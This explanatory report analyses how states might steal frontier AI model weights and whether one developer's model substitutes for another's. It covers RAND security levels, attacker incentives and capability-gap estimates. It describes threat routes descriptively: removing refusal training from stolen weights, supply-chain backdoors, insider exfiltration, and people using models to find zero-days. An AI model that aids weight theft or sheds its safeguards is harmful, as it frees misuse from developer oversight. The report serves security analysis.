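# When One AI Developer's Stolen Model Can Replace Another's: Frontier Model Weights from a State Attacker's Viewpoint

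## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what makes another developer a substitute?

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Training is a long computation that starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the model does a task well, such as predicting text. Companies that sell access to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude keep the weights on servers they control, so customers receive the model's answers but not the file. A government that wants the model itself could try to steal the file. Several companies have such files, so a thief who fails at one company may be able to try another.

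### Why a copy of the weights is a working model

Running a model is arithmetic. The computer turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, which are stored in large tables called matrices, and turns the result into the next word or piece of a word. It repeats these steps for each piece that follows. Anyone with the weights file, the right program and suitable chips can do this without the developer's help and get the same answers as the developer's paying customers.

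In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND named only two things a thief would need besides the weights file. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), or about 750 words of text. The other is the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts connect, which a thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. Producing the weights costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At RAND's price, the GPT-4 sum would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. These models and prices are old, but they give an idea of how much of the expense a thief avoids.

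The thief also escapes supervision. A developer can screen requests on its own servers, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and it can't recall the copy either. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever steals the weights can remove this training.

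The large size of model weights helps the defender. RAND assumed that frontier models take up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and would keep growing, and a defender is more likely to notice or block such a large transfer. Anthropic, for example, limits how fast data can leave its network and requires two people to approve access to weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is.

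Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how a developer uses to build and improve its models, are much smaller than model weights. Thiergart observed that such a secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes it harder to guard than a huge file, and RAND noted that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. A thief who gets only the insights still has to pay for a training run. Stealing only the weights provides a working model immediately, but not the methods for building the next one.

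### The developers and the states

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are among the most capable of their time. Lists of these companies overlap but differ. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, names the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades leading AI companies on safety, leaves out Amazon and Microsoft and adds xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

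Not all of these developers are equally worth stealing from. Some publish the weights of some models for anyone to download, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public. A Chinese intelligence service would also have little need to break into Alibaba, a Chinese company. The obvious targets are the American companies that don't release the weights of their best models, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

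A state attacker is an intelligence service, a military unit or a contractor that steals on behalf of a government. China comes up most often in public discussion, though Thiergart noted that other countries with strong hacking forces may have their own reasons to attack. States can draw on resources that criminals mostly lack. RAND describes dedicated teams that tailor their research to a single target, and access to many zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed. A state that has paid to find a flaw in a widely used program can use it in several operations at little extra cost.

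### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also introduced the scale most people now use to grade AI companies' security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get access to model weights, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, labeled OC1 to OC5 for "operational capacity". They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

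| Level | Attacks that it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
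| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The classes group operations rather than countries. RAND's OC4 covers the kind of operation that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year, and OC5 covers the few that such a power prioritizes, so the same government can appear in both rows. A developer at level 4 might withstand a foreign agency's routine operations but still lose its weights if that agency's leaders made stealing them a priority. How much a state wants a particular company's model depends partly on what else it could get.

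A single grade can hide gaps in a developer's security. RAND stresses that strength against one route of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Excellent software defences do not help if an employee takes a bribe. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND itself judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

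### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out crime syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. The story, which Faisal (2026) recounts in full in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that their security was "well below what you need" against a state as capable as China.

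Rosen proposes cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). These measures could slow the development of new models, which gives a company in a close race a reason to delay them.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems, as Faisal reports. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but it weakens the conclusion much less, because Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its own risk report of August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in that report that its protections did not cover state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer currently meets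 that bar. Its treatment of insiders may help explain the words "just below". RAND's level 3 is meant to cover insider threats, but in May 2025 Anthropic amended its own security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

Other estimates are similar. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, put frontier companies broadly at level 3. None of these sources grades Google separately, but nothing in them suggests that any developer could yet keep out a determined state.

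### No known theft by a state

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a state stealing the weights of a frontier developer's closed model. RAND does count one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered: a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023, and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Neither leak has a known connection to a government.

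Intruders and insiders have taken other things. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about the company's technology. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents on chip design. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that the company can fix them.

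Weights are a special case because a developer can't shut off a stolen copy. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. With it they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, for about two weeks. They never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, and it contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, according to ai.rud.is.

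The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them. A stolen model also might never appear in public. The Washington Times (2024) reported a second-hand account from Edouard Harris of the security firm Gladstone AI that a security official at an AI company was unworried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the company's work had appeared. Harris and his colleagues were baffled that anyone would expect a state to show off what it had stolen. AI companies take the threat seriously enough to recruit from US intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin,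 2026).

### Displacement and two kinds of attacker

Displacement occurs when an attacker switches targets because the original one has become harder to attack. Suppose OpenAI reached level 4 while its rivals stayed at level 3. A state that wanted a frontier model could then steal one from Anthropic or Google instead. If that model served the state's purposes nearly as well, OpenAI's spending would have protected OpenAI without preventing the state from getting a frontier model. If the rival's model were much less useful, the state would have had to settle for a model that met its needs less well.

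A rival developer is a substitute to the extent that its model would give the attacker what the preferred model would have given, and this can differ between attackers. Anthropic's August report describes a related concern about methods of theft. According to ai.rud.is's summary, stricter checks on customers and better defences against copying a model through its answers make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, because they make the other routes harder.

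The argument fits some attackers much better than others. A capability seeker wants a model that can do certain things and does not care which developer made it. For example, a military hacking unit that needs help finding flaws in foreign software could use Google's model if it cannot steal OpenAI's and Google's is about as good at the work.

A company-tasked attacker has orders to get into one named company, or wants something that only that company has. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems. An intelligence service with orders to find out exactly what Anthropic has discovered cannot do so by stealing Google's weights. Better security at Anthropic may stop the attempt or lead the service to spend more on it, but it gives the service no reason to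 try Google instead.

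## How does the purpose of the theft decide what counts as a substitute?

A capability seeker will accept any developer's model that can do what it needs. Writing propaganda takes a much less capable model than breaking into well-guarded power grids, so the same rival model could be a perfect substitute for a propaganda team and nearly useless to a hacking team.

### What a state could do with stolen weights

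One purpose of theft is to misuse a model without its safeguards. After training out the refusals, a thief could use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development, for example, according to Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves would also escape the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push companies towards safe behaviour.

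A state might also steal a model for cyber operations. Lohn (2026), who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, argued in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission on 30 April 2026, that the leading models have begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. A hacking unit can already get some of this help by opening an account, but then the developer may notice. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two people whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates, that used Claude to search for software flaws and found several zero-days in a major security product. If the group had run a stolen copy instead, Anthropic would have had no record of this activity to report.

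Privacy matters for military and intelligence work too. An intelligence service would be very unlikely to send intercepted messages to an American company's servers for translation, but it could process them on its own copy of a model. A domestic or openly downloadable model offers the same privacy, so a model is worth stealing only if it is noticeably better at the work.

A state could also steal a model to help its own industry catch up. Lohn thinks that stolen weights, training methods or chips could lift Chinese companies and weaken American markets and influence. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to the stolen model. The thief would have fewer chips and higher costs than the developer, which could respond by releasing a better model. The developer could also prove the theft if it had trained the model to react to a secret passphrase. Another government might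 pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee is unsure they are worth that much, for similar reasons. Domestic companies could still use the model privately or train their own models on its answers (distillation).

A stolen model might also speed up a state's own AI research by doing some of the work, even if the state lacks the methods used to build the model. Banerjee thinks the most valuable models for this are those that the developer uses internally and has not yet released.

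The last use of a stolen model is learning what a rival can do. When Lohn testified, Anthropic was not offering Mythos to the public, so China would have had to steal the model to test it. Martin reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The ministry has an obvious reason to want to know more about both models if it sees them as risks, though the remarks are not evidence of a plan to steal either one.

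### Why China's incentives are mixed

Lohn warned the commission against assuming that China wants the most capable model as badly as American companies do. Lohn said American companies are racing to build the best systems at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap, freely available models that are good enough for many jobs. China blocks American AI services. That April, the US commerce secretary told senators that China had not bought any of the American AI chips Washington had recently cleared for export.

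Lohn suggests that China may be this cautious because it fears depending on technology the United States could cut off in a crisis, and because it worries that foreign models carry their makers' political views or hidden triggers. But China also recruits AI researchers from abroad, Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused China of training copies on their models' outputs. Lohn therefore calls the incentives to steal "mixed".

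A country that fears being cut off has much less reason to avoid stealing a foreign model than renting one, because nobody can switch off a stolen copy. Hidden triggers would still be a problem in a stolen copy. The preference for good-enough models matters most for substitution, because a country that competes on price and reach loses less by settling for the second-best model. But Lohn is describing national strategy, and a military hacking unit may need more from a model than the country's software industry does.

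### The substitution ratio

Whether a rival's model is good enough also depends on what the state could use without stealing anything. This is the fallback model, such as a domestic model or one that anyone can download. The substitution ratio compares the gains from two possible thefts, both measured from the fallback:

**Substitution ratio = (value of rival's model − value of fallback model) ÷ (value of preferred model − value of fallback model)**

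The ratio is the share of the gain from stealing the preferred model that the state would still get from stealing the rival's. "Value" here means value to one attacker for one purpose, assuming the theft succeeds. A ratio of 1 means the rival's model would serve just as well, while 0 means stealing it would leave the state no better off than stealing nothing. If the rival's model is worse than the fallback, the formula gives a negative number, but the state would keep using the fallback, so the ratio is 0 in practice.

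The fallback has a less obvious effect, which is easier to see after rearranging the formula:

**Substitution ratio = 1 − (value of preferred model − value of rival's model) ÷ (value of preferred model − value of fallback model)**

If the fallback improves while the other two models stay the same, the ratio falls. The rival's model becomes a worse substitute, even though it trails the preferred model by the same amount as before, because the fallback now gives the state much of what the rival's model would have added.

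A better fallback also reduces the gain from stealing either model, and the ratio does not measure that reduction. Banerjee notes that if openly downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen frontier weights add little. A state might then decide that neither theft is worth the risk, whatever the ratio.

### Three shapes of value

How much a better model is worth to an attacker depends on what the attacker wants it for. In a **threshold use**, any model above a certain level of capability will do, and further capability adds nothing. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the host asked Nevo, the director of the RAND centre that produced the report on securing weights, whether stolen weights lose their value once a newer generation arrives. Nevo answered that it depends on the use. If someone can do something terrible with a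 model, they can still do it after the developer has built a better one.

The same reasoning applies to models from different companies. If OpenAI's and Google's models both meet the threshold and the fallback does not, the ratio is 1, even if one is much stronger. If only the preferred model meets it, the ratio is 0, even if the rival's model falls just short.

If the fallback is also good enough for the purpose, the state has nothing to gain from any theft, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. This may already have happened for some cyber work. In June 2026, researchers claimed that GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could find software vulnerabilities as well as Mythos despite being weaker in general (Mallett, 2026, *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*). If they were right, a Chinese unit that only needed to find vulnerabilities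 at that level had no reason to steal Mythos, though a unit that also needed a model to carry out long attacks might still have had a reason.

In a **catch-up use**, a stolen model's value keeps rising with its capability. Helping domestic industry is the clearest example, since a somewhat better model makes for somewhat better products. A rival's model that is more capable than the fallback but less capable than the preferred model then gives a ratio between 0 and 1. Nevo accepted that newer models matter more in this kind of competition between countries, but thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That estimate now looks too high for China, whose models Lohn put about half a year behind the American leaders, and for other states that can download and run the Chinese models.

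In a **leader-only use**, the second-best model is worth little, however good it is. A use can be leader-only when the opponent has the best model. For example, if a defender uses the leading model to find and repair flaws in its own software, an attacker with a weaker model may find only flaws that the defender has already repaired.

| Use | Usual shape of value | Would a rival's model do? |
|---|---|---|
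| Misuse without safeguards | Threshold | Yes, if it clears the bar |
| Cyber operations | Threshold against neglected networks, closer to leader-only against the best defenders | Depends on the target |
| Military and intelligence work | Threshold for routine translation, catch-up for harder analysis | Often |
| Helping domestic industry | Catch-up | Partly |
| Speeding up AI research | Catch-up, or leader-only if a small lead quickly grows | Partly, or hardly at all |
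| Learning what a rival can do | Similar to leader-only, but what matters is who made the model | Rarely |

Cyber operations are hard to classify because targets differ so much. Lohn says that most major past intrusions resulted from lapses such as default passwords and unencrypted data, which an attacker can exploit without the world's best model. Even a defender with a better model may be slow to benefit from it. Operators of important systems often can't restart them at will, so they may install patches long after release, and meanwhile attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. The second-best model is therefore worth more than it would be if everyone installed patches immediately.

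### What a second stolen model would add

The substitution ratio treats the rival's model as a replacement for the preferred one, but a state could also steal both. Economists have a test for this situation. Two goods are substitutes if having one lowers the value of getting the other, and complements if having one raises it. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, start from this idea and extend it to pieces of information. For two models, A and B, the condition is:

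**Value of having both − value of having B < value of having A − value of the fallback**

Model A adds less for a state that already has model B than for a state that has neither. If a use requires only a certain level of capability and both models reach it, the second model adds nothing.

In a catch-up use, the order of the thefts matters. If having both models is worth no more than having the better one, a state that already holds the preferred model gains nothing by stealing the rival's. A state that holds only the rival's would still gain by stealing the preferred model. As a share of the preferred model's value to the state before the first theft, that gain is 1 minus the substitution ratio, so a ratio of 0.8 leaves a fifth. If the ratio is close to 0, as in leader-only uses, a state that has stolen the runner-up's model wants the leader's almost as much as before. The assumption about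 having both fails if the models have different strengths and a state can do more with both than with the better one.

A state that steals a model to learn what rivals can do wants knowledge rather than a tool, so this purpose needs separate treatment. Chen and Waggoner use the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, since each is probably worth less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close and neither is very informative alone. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proved that one source of information can lower the value of another only if its findings could change the decision.

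Suppose Chinese officials are deciding whether to order emergency repairs to the software that runs the country's power grid. Testing a stolen copy of Mythos might settle the question, leaving them little reason to steal GPT-5.5-Cyber too. But if they want to know what each model's developer could do, testing one company's model wouldn't tell them about the other company.

### Choosing one target or attacking all of them

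Protecting one target can displace an attack to another only if the attacker has to choose between them, and a well-funded state may not have to. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who divides protection among several targets and an attacker who observes the division before responding. The attacker ranks the targets by expected payoff, given the protection on each, and attacks as many from the top of the list as its capacity permits. If there are two targets and the attacker can attack only one, extra protection on the first can send it to the second. If it can attack both, it does so however the defender divides the protection. The protection may still make an attack fail, but it can't divert the attacker to a target it was already attacking.

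A state may have reason to attack three companies whose models are close substitutes, because it does not know in advance which attempt will work. Students who can attend only one college apply to several for the same reason. *Modeling reputation-based behavioral biases in school choice* (2024) describes the standard economic model of this choice, by Chade and Smith, in which each application is an independent gamble. As the number of applications grows, the best list expands to include more competitive colleges. By analogy, a state that can make more attempts would add a well-guarded developer with an excellent model to its list.

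Suppose three developers have equally useful models, and a state has a 30% chance of stealing each one, independently of the others. If the state attacks all three developers instead of one, its chance of getting at least one model rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

The extra attempts may also be cheap, because a state can reuse tools it has already paid for. State hacking programmes are also big, so adding a few AI companies to their targets seems unlikely to strain them. RAND cites a report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI's director at the time implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

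Attacking through a shared supplier can lower the cost per target further. In an attack that began in 2019, hackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in SolarWinds software updates. Nevo recounts that 18,000 organisations installed the updates and that the hackers then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention. AI developers that rely on the same supplier could be exposed in the same way. Companies that copy models by training on their answers already copy from several developers at once. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

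If a state attacks every developer, better security at one leaves the risk to the others unchanged, whereas displacement would raise it. In the example of three developers, each with a 30% risk of theft, making one impossible to rob lowers the state's chance of getting at least one model from 66% to 51%. The state may well still get a rival's model, but each rival's risk stays at 30%.

States do have reasons to hold back. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on AI sabotage, points out that a state risks diplomatic harm and retaliation if the United States catches it attacking American companies. Every extra operation is another chance to get caught. Banerjee adds that AI companies would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might have only "one chance", though Banerjee would not be surprised if it had many. If there is only one chance, that could be a reason to attack several companies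 at once, before a discovery at one alerts the others.

Limited resources give an attacker a stronger reason to choose among targets. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys Colonel Blotto games, in which two players divide fixed budgets among several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In some versions, an attacker with a small budget who needs only one breach does best by putting everything into a single target. But in *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022), an attacker whose resources grow can gain by spreading to targets it had previously left alone.

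Even a rich state can mount only a few of the top-priority operations in RAND's highest class. It might run routine operations against every leading developer and assign its best team to only one. If that developer then improved its security, the state could move the team to a rival it was already attacking with routine operations.

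## How many months apart are the leading developers?

A capability seeker choosing between OpenAI's weights and Anthropic's wants to know how much better one model is than the other, and how much better both are than a model it could download for free. People usually state these gaps in months. Analysts estimate them by scoring the models on tests and working out how long it took, or would take, to get from the lower score to the higher one. The estimates depend a good deal on the method.

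### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

AI researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A single benchmark can't track many years of progress, because the best models tend to get close to full marks within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

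Results from different tests can be put on one scale because some models have taken several of them. Suppose an old model took an easy test, a very recent model took a hard one, and a model released between them took both. The middle model's results show how much harder the second test is, so the oldest and newest models can be compared even though they never took the same test.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the mark to expect from a model of a given capability:

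**Expected mark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))**

Marks run from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half marks, and the curve's steepness sets how fast marks rise around that point. The curve is nearly flat far above or below that point, so a good model and a slightly better one get almost the same marks. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and steepness together from all the results, rather than deciding by hand which benchmarks are hard. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. New models and benchmarks change the whole fit, so a model's score can move by a few points after its release.

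Epoch set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but percentages of a score are not. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though not necessarily equally useful. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research group. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time.

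### Two ways to turn points into months

One way is to look back. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. The time since that day is the lag. The other way is to use a trend. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives:

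**Lag in months = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12**

These methods can give very different answers for the same models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Converted to time using the trend, an 8-point gap is 6.9 months rather than four.

The trend spreads two years of progress evenly, while a count from release dates depends on when a few models came out. The two agree only if the frontier has recently gained 14 points a year, and gaining 8 points in four months would be a rate of 24 points a year. Epoch also averaged the months and the points separately, so its four months is not a conversion of the 8 points. It compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

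Epoch's average of four months looks low even for a look-back. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has a score of 151.6 in the data Epoch published with that average. The first closed model to score that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. By the same count, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, was nearly six months behind GPT-5. Epoch must have paired the models differently. For the first half of 2026, "four to seven months" is a safer description of the open-weight lag than "four months".

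### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it topped the ECI for about a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. By July 2026 the leader had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model had led for about seven weeks. New leaders now appear more often than they used to but improve on the previous ones by smaller margins.

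Some of these changes are tiny. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, the news site ProPakistani reported. In the scores Epoch AI published in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 161.3 to 161.0, evidently because of new test results and a new fit.

The seven-week median also describes individual models, but a thief breaks into a company, which can keep its lead by replacing its own top model with a better one. In the July scores, OpenAI led for seven months, from April to November 2025, with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn, apart from a tie between o3 and xAI's Grok 4. But it was never far ahead. When GPT-5 came out with 150 points, Grok 4 was 3 points behind.

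The lead changed at least twice more in the autumn of 2026. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Anthropic retook first place on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, and about a week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names these two as the top models on the index.

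Which model leads depends on the test. Fable 5.2 led on the index that Raschka used on 3 December, while GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a new set of professional tasks in Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own organisation's daily work, such as graphic design and planning research. The two models' predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied for the lead with an average score of 65%.

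So OpenAI and Anthropic are at most weeks apart. Some other American developers are further behind, and how much this gap matters to a thief depends on how good the freely available models are.

### How far behind the fallback is

The gap between open-weight and closed models widens and narrows with each round of releases. Epoch AI put the average at three months and about 7 points before giving its later figure of four months and 8 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of 5 points on 1 September 2026.

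Mozilla also estimated the lag from METR's data on task length and got about 4.4 months. The maximum length of task that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 0.8) as the best open model can. Mozilla considers either kind of model adequate for tasks of under eight hours, so a state that only needs such tasks done would gain little from stealing a model.

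Raschka has the newest figures, which use the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rather than the ECI. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Several major open-weight models were two to six months behind at release: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

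Chinese models have trailed by more than this in the past. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. That average only includes scores through December 2025. The best open-weight models now come from China, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag largely measure the same models, and Kimi's three-month lag is a better guide to late 2026.

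A Chinese agency might also be able to use domestic models whose weights are not public, but in July 2026 this would have given it very little advantage over using public ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 on the ECI, while the downloadable GLM-5.2 scored 152.7.

The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched closed models from six to seven months earlier on a version of the index built from cybersecurity benchmarks. A military hacking unit may therefore gain more from a theft than the general scores suggest.

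### The substitution ratio in November 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Epoch scored it at 174. The best rival, GPT-6 Astra, had a score of 169 by then. At 14 points a year, the 5-point gap is about 4.3 months (5 ÷ 14 × 12).

The ratio also needs a fallback. Taking Epoch's average gap of 8 points from the leader's score gives 166. This is a plausible stand-in for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had come out five days before. On Raschka's index Kimi was level with Fable 5.1, which had 164 on the ECI when GPT-6 Astra had 166. Astra's score later rose by 3 points, and if Fable 5.1's rose as much, it would be at 167. Suppose also that each extra point is worth the same to the attacker. Then:

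**Substitution ratio = (169 − 166) ÷ (174 − 166) = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375**

A state that had to settle for GPT-6 Astra instead of Fable 5.2 would have got 3/8 of the gain, even though Astra's score was 97% of Fable's. That percentage depends on where Epoch set the zero point of its scale. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, Astra would have 69 and Fable 74, which would lower the percentage to 93% but leave the substitution ratio at 3/8.

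Once GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2, both the rival and the leader were 8 points above the fallback, and the ratio was about 1. The trend had put OpenAI's model 4.3 months behind, but OpenAI caught up in about a week. The conversion to months describes how long the frontier as a whole typically takes to gain 5 points. It can't show that a rival has a better model nearly ready for release.

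Whether the fallback's 8 points are converted to four months or seven doesn't affect the ratio either, because converting at any constant rate divides the numerator and denominator by the same number. The choice does affect the estimate of how long a stolen model stays better than a free one.

The rival's model can be worth less than 3/8 as much as the preferred model. Suppose that the fallback improves steadily and that the state benefits each month in proportion to the stolen model's remaining advantage over it. The rival's model then starts with 3/8 of the preferred model's advantage and keeps it for only 3/8 as long, so over its useful life it provides 3/8 × 3/8, or about 14%, of the benefit. The ratio also falls below 3/8 if value follows the length of task a model can complete. If 5 points still double that length, Fable 5.2 could manage tasks 3.0 times as long as the fallback could,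 and GPT-6 Astra tasks 1.5 times as long, so Astra's gain over the fallback would be about a quarter of Fable's.

The July 2026 scores allow the same calculation for five American developers. These scores all come from a single fit, so none has shifted relative to the others between publications. Here the preferred model is GPT-5.5 Pro, and the fallback is GLM-5.2, which scores 152.7.

| Developer and model | ECI score, July 2026 | Points above fallback | Substitution ratio |
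|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 8.6 | (preferred model) |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 8.3 | 0.97 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2.4 | 0.27 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | below it | 0 |

In July, then, a state that couldn't steal OpenAI's model had one excellent substitute rather than four. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have given it about a quarter of the gain, and it could have downloaded a better model than Grok 4.3 Beta. Google has since moved up. Kan and colleagues call its November model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement, though they think people overrate it.

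### How far to trust the scores

These ratios are less exact than they look. In July Epoch AI gave Fable 5 an uncertainty range of 158 to 169, GPT-5.5 Pro 158 to 170, and GLM-5.2 149 to 160, which overlaps with both. Much of this uncertainty is probably shared, because all three scores come from the same benchmarks and the same fit, and an error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the differences between them. The ranking of the best closed models above the best open ones is therefore fairly reliable, though a gap of only a point or two is not.

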